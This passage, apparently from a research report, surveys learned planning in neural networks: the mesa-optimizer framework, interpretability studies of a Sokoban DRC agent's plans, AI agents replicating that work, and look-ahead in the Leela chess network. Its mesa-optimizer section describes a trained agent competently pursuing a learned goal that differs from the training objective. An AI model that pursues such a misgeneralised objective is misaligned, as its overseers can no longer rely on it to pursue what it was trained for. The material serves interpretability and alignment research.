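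Bush and colleagues propose a definition between these two, in which an agent must form plans, evaluate them by predicting their consequences and let them influence its actions. It can make these predictions in any way, with or without an explicit model. This definition fits how this report has used the word "planning" from the start, but behaviour alone cannot show whether an agent meets it.

### Alike outside, different inside

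Two programs that play noughts and crosses show why the internal process can matter. One looks up the best move for every possible position in a table. The other works out all possible continuations and chooses the move with the best guaranteed result. If both break ties in the same way, they make the same move in every position, so no one could tell them apart by watching them play.

If one of the nine squares is blocked before the game begins, the first program has no entry for the new positions. The second still plays perfectly once the square is marked as unavailable. Their earlier games did not show this difference.

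*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) defines an optimizer by its internal process. A system is an optimizer if it searches internally through possible outputs, plans or strategies for those that score well on an objective represented inside it. Only the second program meets this definition. A bottle cap reliably keeps water in a bottle, but it isn't an optimizer because the search for a good design was done by a person, not by the cap.

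Training a neural network is a search, since gradient descent looks for weights that perform well. Hubinger and colleagues call this training process the base optimizer. If the resulting network also runs a search, they call it a mesa-optimizer. They give TreeQN as an example of a network that searches because its designers built it to, and suggest that a sufficiently flexible network might learn a similar algorithm on its own and so become a mesa-optimizer.

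The main concern is that the network's objective may differ from the one used in training. Hubinger and colleagues imagine an agent rewarded for reaching doors in mazes where every door happens to be red. The agent could earn full reward by learning to seek either doors or red things. If it learned to seek red things, then in a new maze with blue doors and other red objects it would still plan competently, but toward the red objects instead of the doors. An agent with only a collection of habits might also go wrong there, but it would be less likely to pursue the wrong goal effectively through an unfamiliar maze. Hubinger said in a 2021 interview on the podcast AXRP that the criterion a model uses to select its outputs becomes an objective of sorts, so it needs to be a good one.

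Hubinger and colleagues also offer a simple model of when training might favour learned search. They measure optimization in bits, where each bit halves the set of remaining possibilities. Training has P bits to spend, and the environment has N kinds of situation, each of which needs a completely different policy. Building a search that contributes x bits in every situation costs f(x) bits, and training divides the rest among the N situations. Each situation then receives

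(P − f(x))/N + x.

If P is 1,000 and f(x) is x², the best choice with 10 kinds of situation is x = 5, which raises the total per situation from 100 bits to 102.5. With 40 kinds, the best choice is x = 20, which raises the total from 25 bits to 35. The more varied the environment, the more a network gains from working out its answer as it runs. Hubinger and colleagues expect memory to help too, because a network that can store intermediate results has more time to finish a computation.

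The DRC fits both conditions to some extent, since it has a memory and trained on 900,000 levels. But those levels don't each need a different policy. A rule such as "never push a box into an empty corner" applies to all of them, and training can build many such rules directly into the weights. Hubinger and colleagues acknowledge that their model rests on questionable assumptions, and that it is hard to tell whether a given network is an optimizer because "optimizer" has no general and precise definition. Taufeeque and colleagues found a plan inside the DRC that guides its actions. They found no sign that the network compares several complete plans by value, but they have low confidence that it does not.

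## How the Sokoban network forms its plans

Bush and colleagues tested whether the DRC meets their three conditions for planning: forming plans, evaluating them and acting on them. They trained a DRC(3,3) on 250 million moves of Sokoban, looked for a plan in its activations, watched the plan change, and then altered it to see whether the agent's behaviour changed to match. Taufeeque and colleagues, at the research organisation FAR.AI, were running similar experiments at the time on a DRC(3,3) they had trained for two billion moves. A later FAR.AI study traced the plan in that second network to individual weights.

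### A plan stored square by square

The DRC has a separate memory for each square of the board, so Bush and colleagues guessed that it would also store its plan square by square. They looked for two facts about every square: the direction of the keeper's next step onto it, and the direction in which a box will next leave it. Each fact has five possible values, the four directions and "never". The correct values can't be known until the level is over, because they depend on what the agent does later.

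They trained linear probes to predict these answers from the 32 numbers that one layer stores for one square. Such a probe has only 160 weights, too few to compute a route itself. Most squares belong to the class "never", so a probe that always gave that answer would look accurate. The researchers therefore scored the probes by F1, averaged over the five classes. F1 combines the share of a class's predictions that are correct with the share of its cases that the probe identifies.

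The probes did far better with the network's activations than with the picture of the board. Adding the activations of the eight surrounding squares barely helped, so each square's memory seems to contain its own piece of the plan. The predictions, drawn as arrows on the board, mostly form connected routes from boxes to targets. Many of these plans have a missing or wrong arrow, more often in the keeper's path than in the boxes' routes.

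### Watching a plan change

To see how plans develop, Bush and colleagues made the agent stand still for five moves at the start of 1,000 levels. This gave the network 15 extra ticks, or runs through its layers, on an unchanged board. The probes' F1 scores rose over those ticks, which means the arrows came to match the agent's later behaviour more closely.

In levels built to make the process visible, routes grew forward from boxes and backward from targets, often several at once. Some routes changed as they formed. In one level, the first arrows led a box down a short corridor where the keeper could not have got behind it to finish the push. A few ticks later, the arrows showed a longer route that avoided the corridor. In other levels, the routes for two boxes first led to the same target, then one switched to a free target.

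This is the main evidence for the second condition, that the agent evaluates its plans, but it consists mostly of selected examples. The correction also sometimes fails. Taufeeque and colleagues describe a level in which their agent tries indefinitely to put two boxes on one target.

Bush and colleagues also changed some levels during play. When they added a wall across a planned route, the network formed a new route around it. When they removed a wall to open a shortcut, the network switched to the shortcut in three of the five levels they illustrate, but not in the other two. They suggest that the network may treat some routes as complete and stop searching for alternatives. The network also formed routes between boxes and targets on boards with no keeper, where no plan could be carried out, though in some of these levels the routes later faded.

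A more systematic test used levels with a box and a target at the far end of a corridor, and a second target at the entrance with a second box right beside it. Pushing the second box onto the entrance target looks attractive but blocks the corridor. If the network has to extend a path back from the far end before this problem affects its choice, longer corridors should require more thinking steps. To solve at least half of the levels, the agent needed no thinking steps for corridors of 2 squares, two for 10 squares and three for 14 squares. This dependence on distance would not obviously appear if the network only needed extra steps to process a new board.

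### Forcing the longer route

For the third condition, Bush and colleagues edited the agent's plan. They built 25 levels in which the keeper could reach the boxes by a short or a long path, and 25 in which one box had a short and a long route to its target. They rotated and reflected these to get 200 levels of each type. Without intervention, the agent took the short route.

A trained probe has a vector of 32 weights for each answer. Adding the vector for "never" to a square's memory should make the network treat that square as unused. The researchers added it to squares along the short route, and added the vector for the appropriate direction at the start of the long route. An attempt succeeded if the agent then solved the level by the long route. For comparison, they repeated this with random vectors of similar size.

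| Layer edited | Keeper's path: probe vectors | Random vectors | Box's route: probe vectors | Random vectors |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

Random vectors worked surprisingly often, and their success varied enormously between sets, perhaps because almost any strong disturbance on the short way can push the agent off it. The gap is still large, especially in the third layer. After the edits, the arrows also changed to show the long way, so the agent seems to have followed a new plan rather than found another path by chance.

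Bush and colleagues also studied when the plans emerge during training. They saved a copy of the network after every million moves for the first 50 million. For each copy, they measured how well the probes could read the plan and how many more of 1,000 medium levels the agent solved when given five thinking steps. The two were strongly correlated, and thinking steps reliably helped only once the plan was fairly easy to read. Both quantities rise as training goes on, so the correlation alone is weaker evidence than the edits.

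### The same idea on ordinary hard levels

Taufeeque and colleagues ran their tests on the hard set of standard levels, where steering an agent is more difficult than in handmade levels with two clear routes. They also defined their terms more strictly. They define a plan as a sequence of future actions. A network causally represents a plan if a simple model can decode the plan from the network's activations, and if changing those activations changes the agent's actions to match. To count as search, the process must also generate several complete or partial plans, evaluate their predicted outcomes and select the plan with the highest value.

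Their network has 1.29 million weights, but the comparison by Guez, Mirza and colleagues lists 2.0 million for the same design. The original team confirmed privately that the two networks are about the same size and that some of the published counts were typos.

Given activations from all three layers, a probe for box directions predicted more than 90% of box moves 50 steps before they happened. To edit the plan, Taufeeque and colleagues made the smallest change to a square's activations that would raise the probe's score for a chosen direction to a set level and bring its scores for the other answers to zero. The agent followed the edit in 49.3% of cases on average.

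Many of the failures were pushes that would have trapped the box in an obvious way. The researchers therefore also report a best case of 82.5%, in which they try all three alternative directions and count a success if any of them works without such a trap. The best case is generous because it allows three attempts, but the average is arguably too harsh because it counts a failure whenever the network avoids a push that would ruin the level. When the researchers stopped editing, the agent usually dropped an inferior plan and formed a better one.

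The probes for the keeper's steps had much less effect, 7.1% on average and 20.7% at best, although Bush and colleagues had found the keeper's path easier to change than a box's. The difference probably comes from the levels. Later work at FAR.AI found that the network's plan for the keeper affects its moves only when the keeper is not pushing a box, which is the situation the handmade levels tested. In ordinary play, the box plan mostly determines where the keeper goes.

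### Pacing

The agent sometimes walks in a small circle without touching a box. It loses 0.1 points for each step in this version of the game, so training should discourage the habit. Taufeeque and colleagues argue that the habit persists because it gives the network time to finish its plan before making a move it cannot undo.

The agent made 13,702 of these cycles on medium levels, and most began within the first five moves. On hard levels, the probe's F1 score was 51% at the start of a cycle, compared with 68% at the same point in episodes without one, so the agent tended to cycle when its plan was poor. The score rose by 0.96 points per step during cycles and 0.60 otherwise, while the plan grew by about 2.0 squares per step during cycles and 1.4 otherwise.

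Two experiments tested this explanation. In the first, forcing the agent to think for six steps at the start of a level removed about 75% of the early cycles. In the second, the researchers replaced a cycle the agent was about to begin with the same number of thinking steps. In at least 60% of levels, the agent then made the same moves for 30 steps or more as it had after the cycle in the original run.

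They also retrained the network with an extra action that did nothing and carried a smaller penalty than a move. The smaller this penalty was, the more often the agents stood still, but the total time they spent standing still or circling hardly changed. Training therefore seems to favour some delay, and the agents delayed in whichever way was penalised least.

The researchers call this pacing purposeful, which may go further than the evidence. A probe for whether the agent was currently in a cycle had an F1 score of only 31%, compared with 13% for always answering yes. A simpler explanation is that the keeper wanders when no plan is strong enough to direct it, and training has preserved this because pushing boxes too early is worse. Pacing would then be useful even if the network had no internal signal that it needs more time.

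Either way, the finding helps explain the gain from thinking steps in the previous section. In levels that the agent solved only with six thinking steps, it put its first box on a target about four moves too early without those steps. The extra time let the plan develop before that push.

### Looking for the values of rival plans

Taufeeque and colleagues found a plan that guides behaviour but could not find a mechanism that compares plans. They trained probes to predict the network's estimate of future reward. A probe given the whole board accounted for at least 97.7% of the variation in this estimate. Probes limited to one square did worse, and their outputs showed no pattern of different values for competing routes. Averages over the board contained most of the information, so the network may just be counting the squares the agent expects to visit.

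They also found only a weak relation between the number of thinking steps each level required and the number of positions A* search examined. They concluded, with low confidence, that the network does not generate several plans, evaluate them and choose the best. Low confidence is appropriate because a probe can miss a value stored in an unexpected form, and the network could search by a method other than A*, for which different levels are hard.

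### Channels that hold the paths

In *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (2025), presented at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2026, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues examined the same FAR.AI network without relying on probes. Each of its three layers outputs 32 numbers per square, and the values of one such number across the whole board form a map, or channel. The researchers inspected all 96 channels.

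| What the channel shows | Number |
| --- | --- |
| The direction in which a box will leave each square | 20 |
| The direction in which the keeper will leave each square | 10 |
| A mixture of two or more directions | 29 |
| The keeper's next move | 8 |
| Positions of targets, boxes or the keeper | 8 |
| No clear meaning | 21 |

The 59 channels in the first three rows are called path channels. If a "box right" channel is strongly active at a square, a box that reaches that square will go right. In some channels, a strongly negative value has this role instead. The plan is visible in single channels without a probe.

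To test these labels, the researchers erased what a group of channels had carried over from earlier moves and let the network recompute those channels from the latest board. Doing this to the 59 path channels cut the success rate by 57.6%, while doing it to the other 37 channels cut the rate by 10.5%. Because the groups differ in size, the researchers also tested 37 randomly chosen path channels, and the success rate fell by 41.3%. Long-term information is therefore concentrated in the path channels, though not confined to them.

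Editing the channels also steered the agent better than editing along the directions found by probes. By the same kind of best-case measure, edits to the box channels worked in 86.3% of cases, compared with 82.5% for the earlier box probe. For the keeper, the figures were 53.2% and 20.7%. Taufeeque and colleagues explain that the probes gave some weight to channels that correlate with future moves but don't influence behaviour, so part of each edit had no effect. Edits to the channels for the next move worked about 99% of the time, as expected for channels so close to the output.

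The network needs several channels per direction partly because boxes can cross the same square at different times. Short-term channels cover roughly the next ten moves, and long-term channels cover the 40 after that. Suppose one box will cross a square to the right in three moves, and another will cross it downwards in 20. The network holds the downward push in a long-term channel, because the active "right" signal blocks it from the short-term one. Once the first box has passed, that signal disappears and the downward push moves into the short-term channel.

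### How a path grows

The network builds its paths with convolutions. Four processes do most of the work:

1. Starting. Weights that read the picture activate a few squares next to boxes, targets and the keeper.
2. Extending. Kernels copy an active "right" signal to the next square on the right, which extends a path forward, and to the square on the left, which extends one backward. Others, with smaller weights, pass activity between directions so that a path can turn.
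3. Stopping. Walls, targets and boxes add negative values that keep a path from running on past them.
4. Competing. Short-term channels for different directions inhibit one another at the same square, so usually only one of them stays active.

In the small level below, B is a box, T is its target and # is a wall. The keeper, not shown, has room to get behind the box for every push. The arrows show an idealised version of the plan as it forms.

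```
Level        Start        1 update     2 updates

. . . . .    . . . . .    . . . . .    . . . . .
. B . . #    . → . . #    . → → . #    . → → ↓ #
. # # . #    . # # . #    . # # ↓ #    . # # ↓ #
. # # . #    . # # ↓ #    . # # ↓ #    . # # ↓ #
# # # T #    # # # T #    # # # T #    # # # T #
```

One half of the path grows right from the box, and the other grows up from the target, although its arrows point down because that is how the box will travel. They meet at the corner, where the box could in principle continue right or turn down. A simplified formula for the "right" signal R shows how the network settles this. With D for the "down" signal, i for the row and j for the column,

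R(i, j) ← squash[ a · (R(i, j − 1) + R(i, j + 1)) + b · (D(i − 1, j) + D(i, j + 1)) + c · (R(i, j) − D(i, j)) + e(i, j) ].

The term with a extends straight paths in both directions, and the term with b adds turns. The term with c makes the signal reinforce itself and compete with its rival. The input from the picture, e, is negative at walls, and "squash" keeps the result within a fixed range. The formula for D is the same with the directions exchanged. The real network spreads these sums over several gates, layers and channels, and has two more directions.

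Suppose a is 0.6 and b is 0.3. In both signals, a wall counts as −1, an active square as 1 and any other square as 0. At the corner, "right" receives 0.6 from the path on its left. The wall on its right adds −0.6 through the term with a and −0.3 through the term with b, which brings the total for "right" to −0.3. "Down" receives 0.6 from the path below and 0.3 from the turn, for a total of 0.9. Both signals were previously zero at the corner, so c has no effect in this update, but from the next update it strengthens "down" and suppresses "right".

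The keeper's moves follow from the box's path. To push a box down, the keeper must stand on the square above it, and the network's "keeper down" channel copies the "box down" channel shifted up by one square. The keeper's channels have their own extension kernels, which connect the keeper's current position to the place where it has to push. A few more channels pick out the direction at the keeper's square, and this becomes the next move. After each move, the new picture cancels the part of the plan the agent has just carried out.

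Most of this activity does not depend on the LSTM's gated memory. Replacing the stored memory with its average at the start of every move reduced the success rate by about 21%, and doing the same to the forget gate reduced it by less than 3%. When the layers' previous outputs were replaced in the same way, the network could not solve any level. The plan persists from move to move mainly because the convolutions keep feeding it back into the network.

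### Dead ends and rival routes

The same kernels that extend a path can also erase it. When a path runs into a wall, the wall's negative value spreads back along the path square by square, as a positive value would. Taufeeque and colleagues traced this in a 20×20 level. A path growing backward from the target reached a junction and went straight on, because the weights for straight paths are larger than those for turns. It met a wall, turned, and met another. Negative values then spread back and weakened the path at the junction until the other direction became active, and this new route eventually joined the path growing from the box.

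When the researchers forced the values at the second wall to be positive, the path did not retreat, and the final plan led straight through the wall. They repeated the test at many similar moments in 512 levels, where a negative neighbour had apparently just erased part of a path. Making the neighbour positive preserved the path in 85.1% of cases for long-term channels and 48.9% for short-term ones. The short-term figure may be lower because negative values in those channels also have other uses, including competition between directions.

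The competition is clearest in a level where a box can reach its target equally well by going down and then right, or right and then down. Both routes were active at first, but within two moves the slightly stronger one had suppressed the other. When the researchers removed the connections between the "down" and "right" channels, both routes stayed active.

In 2024, Taufeeque and colleagues found no sign that the network represented several plans at once, and no mechanism for deciding between them. The later study found both in the same network, at least for alternative routes of a single box. Competition between routes could also explain why Bush and colleagues' agent sometimes ignored a new shortcut, since an established route suppresses any competing route that starts to form.

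### Compared with the values in a VIN

The extension kernels are similar to the planning step of a value iteration network (VIN). Both apply one local rule repeatedly at every square, so information about a distant target travels across the board step by step. Tamar and colleagues built this process into the VIN, whereas the DRC's designers supplied layers that could compute it and the network learned the rule during training.

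A VIN spreads values outward from the goal alone, estimating how much reward the agent can collect from each cell. The DRC instead extends paths from both the box and the target, which takes fewer updates. In the level above, the two halves meet after two updates, whereas a path from the target alone would take four to reach the box. At the end, a VIN has a value, and so a best move, for every cell that the goal's influence has reached, while the DRC has directions only for squares on a planned path.

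The DRC's signals also don't measure how long a path is. Taufeeque and colleagues drew two unfinished routes into the network's starting activations, one 13 squares long and the other 7, each with two squares missing before the target. The network completed both and chose the longer one. When the longer route lacked three squares and the shorter one two, it chose the shorter. The DRC normally takes the shorter route because it is usually the first to connect. A VIN with a discount of 0.9 would prefer the shorter route however the routes had been found, because a reward of 1 would be worth about 0.48 by that route and 0.25 by the longer.

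The DRC represents separate paths for the boxes and the keeper, roughly divided into sooner and later moves, and this is evidently enough to solve most levels. Like the VIN, it does not represent whole future boards, as far as anyone has found.

### Larger boards and other copies

The DRC also has trouble with long distances. Its last layers fit only a 10×10 board, but Taufeeque and colleagues had already replaced them with a small probe that reads the next move from the convolutional layers, which work on a board of any size. With the probe, the network solved some levels with three to four times the area of those in training. But it failed on simple zigzag corridors on boards of 16×16 or larger, no matter how long it ran.

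The path channels show why. On a 40×40 board, their activity faded as the path grew, and the path couldn't extend beyond 10 to 15 squares. Training on small boards had made the kernels only as strong as those boards required. Taufeeque and colleagues multiplied the weights that carry activity forward by 1.2, with no further training, and the network solved zigzags up to 25×25 and a 40×40 version of the level with the dead end. The main text of "Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels" gives the factor as 1.4, but according to its appendix, that setting made the plan on a 40×40 board get stuck in a loop. The result strongly supports the explanation, because the researchers used it to predict a repair that worked. On much larger boards, however, the activity fades again.

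They also trained four more copies from different random starting weights and labelled their channels automatically. All four had long-term and short-term path channels and kernels that extended paths in both directions, and most showed the full pattern of competition between directions. The automatic labels agreed only moderately with the manual ones in the original network, so this replicates the broad design but not every detail. In the original network, the competition appeared after about 19 million of the two billion training moves.

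It is less clear how far the result extends beyond this architecture. Bush and colleagues report signs of plans in DRCs with other numbers of layers and ticks, in a ResNet playing Sokoban, and in a DRC playing a small version of Pac-Man. Taufeeque and colleagues also predicted box moves from a ResNet's activations, with an F1 score of 84.5%. A ResNet has no memory, so it must recompute its plan for every move, improving it from layer to layer. Nobody has traced the weights of these networks in the same detail.

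### AI agents repeat the investigation

*Can AI Agents Make Open-Ended Scientific Discovery?* (Du and Chung, October 2026) used the DRC to test whether AI systems can do this kind of research. Chung also worked with Bush. Du and Chung gave six AI agents a trained network and a copy of the game, and asked them whether model-free agents form internal plans and how those plans guide behaviour. The agents ran on models from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic and had no internet access. They could propose experiments, run them, and publish short papers for one another in a shared environment called Station.

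Before the runs, Du and Chung divided the main results of Bush and colleagues into 11 findings: four about probes, four about how plans form, and three about interventions. The AI agents recovered an average of 8.33 findings (75.8%) over three runs. Two other research systems recovered between 6.1% and 19.2%, mostly findings about probes. OpenAI's model GPT-5.5, which also ran one of the six agents, scored the reports. One of the original researchers checked six reports without knowing which system had written them, and agreed with 64 of the model's 66 scores.

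Station's agents were better at finding the network's plans than at explaining them, and they did not discover that the network grows paths from both ends. In Station, a supervising agent kept the others to their chosen topics, and the agents received regular prompts to reconsider whether their work mattered. Without these two features, recovery fell to 57.9%. It fell most for the interventions, which build on earlier results. Du and Chung also asked one of the original researchers to rate 24 of the agents' proposals that went beyond the original findings. The researcher gave three quarters of them a 1 or 2 out of 5.

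The models could have learned about the original study in training, since it came out in 2025. But the other systems ran on some of the same models and recovered little, so memory alone does not seem to be enough. The recovered findings had to come with experimental evidence, so the runs partly replicate the probing results, though on a network that the researchers supplied.

### Is it search?

Whether the DRC plans depends on the definition of planning, but its mechanism is now understood well enough to identify where it meets each definition and where it falls short.

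The DRC meets the three conditions for planning that Bush and colleagues set. It forms routes, the routes guide its actions, and obstacles cause it to abandon routes that would fail. This last process is the only evaluation that anyone has traced in detail. It checks whether a box can follow a path, and it predicts consequences only in that it marks where each push would take the box.

Under a stricter definition, planning requires a model of the environment. The extension kernels contain part of such a model. They encode that a push to the right moves a box one square to the right, and the negative values encode that walls block it. A planner such as MCTS can also use its model to predict the whole board after a given move. Researchers have not found anything in the DRC that could make such a prediction.

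The network meets part of the definition of search that Taufeeque and colleagues used in 2024, which counts partial plans, because it generates rival partial paths and selects one. Whether it selects by value is harder to say. Taufeeque and colleagues now compare the path signals to Q-values, because targets supply positive activity, obstacles supply negative activity, and the strongest signal determines the direction. They also match parts of the network to what they regard as the four components of any search algorithm: a representation of states, a model of transitions, a rule for what to explore next, and a value for choosing between plans. But the test with two unfinished routes shows that the network selects the path whose signal arrives first or strongest, rather than the path with the best outcome, so it is better described as searching for a workable route than for the best one.

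The most ambitious claim in "Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels" is that the DRC settles whether agents can be mesa-optimizers. The paper identifies the path signals as the learned value and notes that this value differs from the training reward, which penalised every step. The difference is harmless here because the first route to connect is usually short.

This claim seems too strong. Hubinger and colleagues require an objective that the system represents and uses to judge candidates. In MuZero, the value of a sequence of moves is a separate number, and one could replace the value network and keep the search. In the DRC, the same signals represent the route, the support for it and the result of the choice, and no one has isolated an objective that the rest of the network uses. A stronger test would be to edit only the signals that mark targets, so that they mark another object, and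 see whether the network plans equally well to push boxes to that object.

The mechanism also explains only how the network finds a route for one box. Part of Sokoban's difficulty is deciding which box goes first and which target each should take. Taufeeque and colleagues cannot yet explain how the network switches between boxes partway through a plan, which it sometimes does to save walking, or why moving the keeper by one square can change the plan. If the network ever compares complete solutions, it probably does so when making these choices.

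## Look-ahead in the chess network Leela

Leela Chess Zero, or Leela, is an open-source chess engine that combines a neural network with Monte Carlo tree search, as DeepMind's AlphaZero does. The network has a policy head, which gives a probability for each legal move, and a value head, which predicts a win, draw or loss. Its developers trained it to guide the search, but it also plays strongly without the search, choosing each move in a single pass through its layers. Unlike the Sokoban network, it carries no memory between moves, so any look-ahead must happen within that pass.

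Leela's training somewhat encourages look-ahead, because the network has to predict the result of a search without running one. As in MuZero, the policy head learns to predict the share of its visits that a tree search gave each move. *Beyond Search-Imitation* (2026) points out that this is an imperfect way to train a network that will play without search, because visit shares are only a noisy guide to the best move and a player without search reaches different positions than one with search.

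### Playing strength without search

Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024), in *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, measured how much strength chess programs keep without search. They also trained a 270-million-weight network of their own on positions from 10 million human games. The conventional engine Stockfish had estimated the chance of winning for each of the 15.3 billion legal moves in these positions. The network rates every legal move, and the program plays the best one. The table gives each program's rating from a tournament between them and the share of 10,000 puzzles it solved completely.

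| Program | Search during play | Rating | Puzzles solved |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Leela, policy only | None | 2292 | 88.6% |
| Leela, value only | One move | 2418 | 95.9% |
| Leela, complete | 400 simulations | 2858 | 99.6% |
| AlphaZero, policy only | None | 1777 | 56.1% |
| AlphaZero, complete | 400 simulations | 2470 | 95.6% |
| Ruoss and colleagues' network | None | 2299 | 95.4% |
| Stockfish | 0.05 seconds per legal move | 2711 | 99.8% |

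The "value only" version tries each legal move and evaluates the resulting position, so it already searches one move deep. On this rating scale, a player who is 400 points ahead should score about 91%. Leela's policy alone is 566 points behind the complete engine and should score about 4% against it.

The network trained by Ruoss and colleagues reached a rating of 2895 in fast games against humans on Lichess, which is grandmaster level, but only 2299 against other programs. Part of the gap may come from differences between the two pools of players, but strong human players who analysed the games found that the network lost most of its games against programs through a single tactical blunder. It is also slow to finish won games. In one game, a smaller version with 9 million weights could force checkmate in three moves or in five, and it chose the slower mate because both counted as a 100%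 chance of winning. Neither version stores a plan from one move to the next, so it can switch between winning plans without finishing any of them. In such positions, Ruoss and colleagues let Stockfish choose among the top moves, so the rating includes a little help from search.

These networks play worse in unfamiliar positions. In Fischer random chess, which shuffles the back-rank pieces at the start, the smaller version's rating fell from 2054 to 1539. *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess* (2025) describes a similar fall, towards amateur level, for the largest version. The pieces still move as usual, so much of the networks' strength must depend on the kinds of position they trained on.

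### A token for every square

The Leela network that most of these studies examine is a transformer, the type of network used in today's language models. A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and represents each token as a list of numbers. Leela treats each of the board's 64 squares as a token and represents it as 768 numbers, which 15 layers update in turn.

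Information moves between squares through attention. Each layer has 24 attention heads, and each head computes an attention weight for every pair of squares, which sets how much information the first square receives from the second. Each head therefore has 64 × 64 = 4,096 of these weights, and the whole network has about 1.5 million. The final score for a move depends only on the numbers stored at the square the piece leaves and the square where it lands.

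This layout makes the network easier to study because researchers know where to look. If the network represents a later rook move to h4, that information may well be stored at h4. Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) built their experiments on this guess in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*. They tested whether the network represents future moves and whether it uses them to choose its current move. They did not test the separate claim that it compares several lines of play.

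### Choosing the puzzles

Strong players handle many positions by habit, so look-ahead would be hard to detect in an average position. Jenner and colleagues started with 900,000 Lichess puzzles, each with one winning move and a recorded best line for both sides. They call the player's move the 1st move, the opponent's reply the 2nd and the player's follow-up the 3rd.

"Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network" used a much weaker network, with 390,000 weights, to filter out easy puzzles. A puzzle was discarded if the weaker network gave more than 10% probability to any of the player's correct moves. Leela had to give each of those moves at least 50%, since a network that fails a puzzle can't be expected to represent its solution. The weaker network also had to give the opponent's reply a fairly high probability, because otherwise the 3rd move could not be predicted.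 This left about 22,500 puzzles, or 2.5% of the original set.

This selection favours sacrifices. The opponent's reply lands on the square the player has just moved to, usually to capture the piece, in 83% of the remaining puzzles, compared with 47% before filtering. Most of the effects below are considerably stronger in puzzles with such a reply than in the rest.

### Patching one position

In one of the puzzles, White wins by moving a knight to g6. Black has to capture it with a pawn, and White then moves a rook from d4 to h4 with checkmate. To find out where the network stores what it needs to choose the knight move, Jenner and colleagues used activation patching, a form of causal intervention:

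1. Make a slightly altered position in which the knight move is no longer good. Here the alteration is at h6.
2. Run the network on the altered position and record its activations.
3. Run it on the original position, but after one chosen layer, replace the numbers at one chosen square with those from the altered run.
4. Let the remaining layers finish, and see how far the probability of the knight move falls.

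Altering the position by putting an enemy pawn where it attacks g6 would spoil the move for an obvious reason, so patching would reveal little about look-ahead. Jenner and colleagues generated a few hundred small alterations per position by adding a pawn, removing a pawn or moving another piece. They kept those that cut Leela's probability for the best move below 10% but hardly changed the weaker network's probability for it. From these, they chose the one that least changed the weaker network's probabilities across all moves. The difference between the two positions should therefore mainly affect computations that Leela performs and the weaker network does not.

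In the example, patching h6 has the largest effect in the early layers, as expected, since the boards differ there. In the middle layers the important square is h4, where the rook will deliver checkmate two moves later. In the late layers it is g6, which the network uses to score the knight move. The boards are the same at h4, so the information that makes this square important must have come from other squares during the computation.

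The same sequence appears on average over all the puzzles. Jenner and colleagues measure effects in log odds, the logarithm of p/(1 − p). After layer 10, patching the square of the 3rd move lowers the log odds of the correct move by 1.88, which would reduce a probability of 50% to 13%. For comparison, they patched the most influential of the other squares in each puzzle, excluding the altered square and the square of the 1st move. This lowered the log odds by 0.55 on average, enough to reduce 50% to 37%. The control is strict because the square was chosen from about 61 for having the largest effect.

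The square of the opponent's reply had no comparable effect of its own. Jenner and colleagues suggest that the reply may be too obvious in these puzzles, or that hiding the opponent's best reply doesn't make the player's move look worse.

### From a later move back to the present one

If the network uses the rook move to choose the knight move, information has to travel from h4 to g6. Jenner and colleagues patched one attention head at a time, and head 12 in layer 12 had by far the largest effect. In 29.8% of puzzles, the largest of that head's 4,096 attention weights was the one that moves information from the 3rd move's square to the 1st move's square.

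In over a tenth of the puzzles, setting that one weight to zero cut the correct move's log odds by more than 1.5, enough to take a probability of 50% down to 18%. Setting the head's other 4,095 weights to zero together did much less. This is strong evidence of a specific route, though the route matters greatly only in a minority of puzzles. When the opponent's reply lands on a different square from the player's first move, the other 4,095 weights together matter more than that one.

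Other heads seem to help work out what a future move would achieve. In 78 of the 360 heads, attention follows the way a piece moves (22 for knights, 27 for bishops and 29 for rooks). A rook head, for example, could carry information from h4 to the squares a rook there would attack. To test this, Jenner and colleagues took puzzles whose solutions continue beyond the 3rd move and cut the information leaving the square of that move, but only in heads that match the piece making it. They left the connection to the piece's starting square intact so that the network could still consider the move itself. In 60% of the puzzles, the log odds of the correct first move fell by at least 1.5. Cutting the heads for other pieces, or the connections from a random square, had little effect.

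### Reading the third move

These interventions show that the square of the 3rd move matters, but not that the network has identified the move. For that, Jenner and colleagues trained a probe. It is slightly more complex than a linear probe because it scores pairs of squares. Given the activations x at the square where the first move lands, it scores every square y as a candidate for the 3rd move:

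score(y) = (U·h(y)) · (V·x) + c,

where h(y) stands for the activations at y, and training sets the matrices U and V and the constant c. Attention heads compute their weights in much the same way. A second probe of the same form then predicts which square the piece comes from.

On puzzles kept out of its training, the probe found the 3rd move's destination 92% of the time using activations from layer 12. It found the destination only 15% of the time using a copy of the network with random weights, so the probe isn't solving the puzzles by itself. The 92% figure depends on how the puzzles were selected, since each has one clear line that Leela plays correctly. In these positions, the network represents a move two turns ahead, and the interventions show that it uses information stored at that move's square.

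### Further ahead, in some positions

Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, applied the same methods to the same network, using puzzles with longer solutions. Patching the square of the 5th move had a clear effect in most kinds of puzzle. For the 7th move the effect was small, and a probe did only slightly better than on a random network, so seven moves (four by the player and three by the opponent) is probably close to the limit of Leela's look-ahead.

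The results varied greatly with the type of position. Cruz sorted the puzzles by where successive moves land and found a pattern that held for the 3rd and 5th moves and partly for the 7th.

| Where the moves land | Effect of patching the player's next square |
| --- | --- |
| The opponent answers on the square the player moved to, and the player continues elsewhere | Strong |
| All three moves land on different squares | Moderate |
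| The player's next move lands where the opponent has just moved | Weak |

Head 12 in layer 12 follows roughly the same pattern. It also matters more when the line ends in checkmate, while another head in the same layer matters more when it doesn't. In three-move puzzles of the other two types, no single head stood out. Leela therefore seems to have several specialised mechanisms, some of which it reuses for moves at different distances, rather than one procedure for looking ahead in any position.

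Cruz also found that a probe could read the opponent's future moves, although patching the squares of those moves had no marked direct effect. The network may use these moves indirectly, but this evidence alone shows only that it represents them.

### Look-ahead or long patterns

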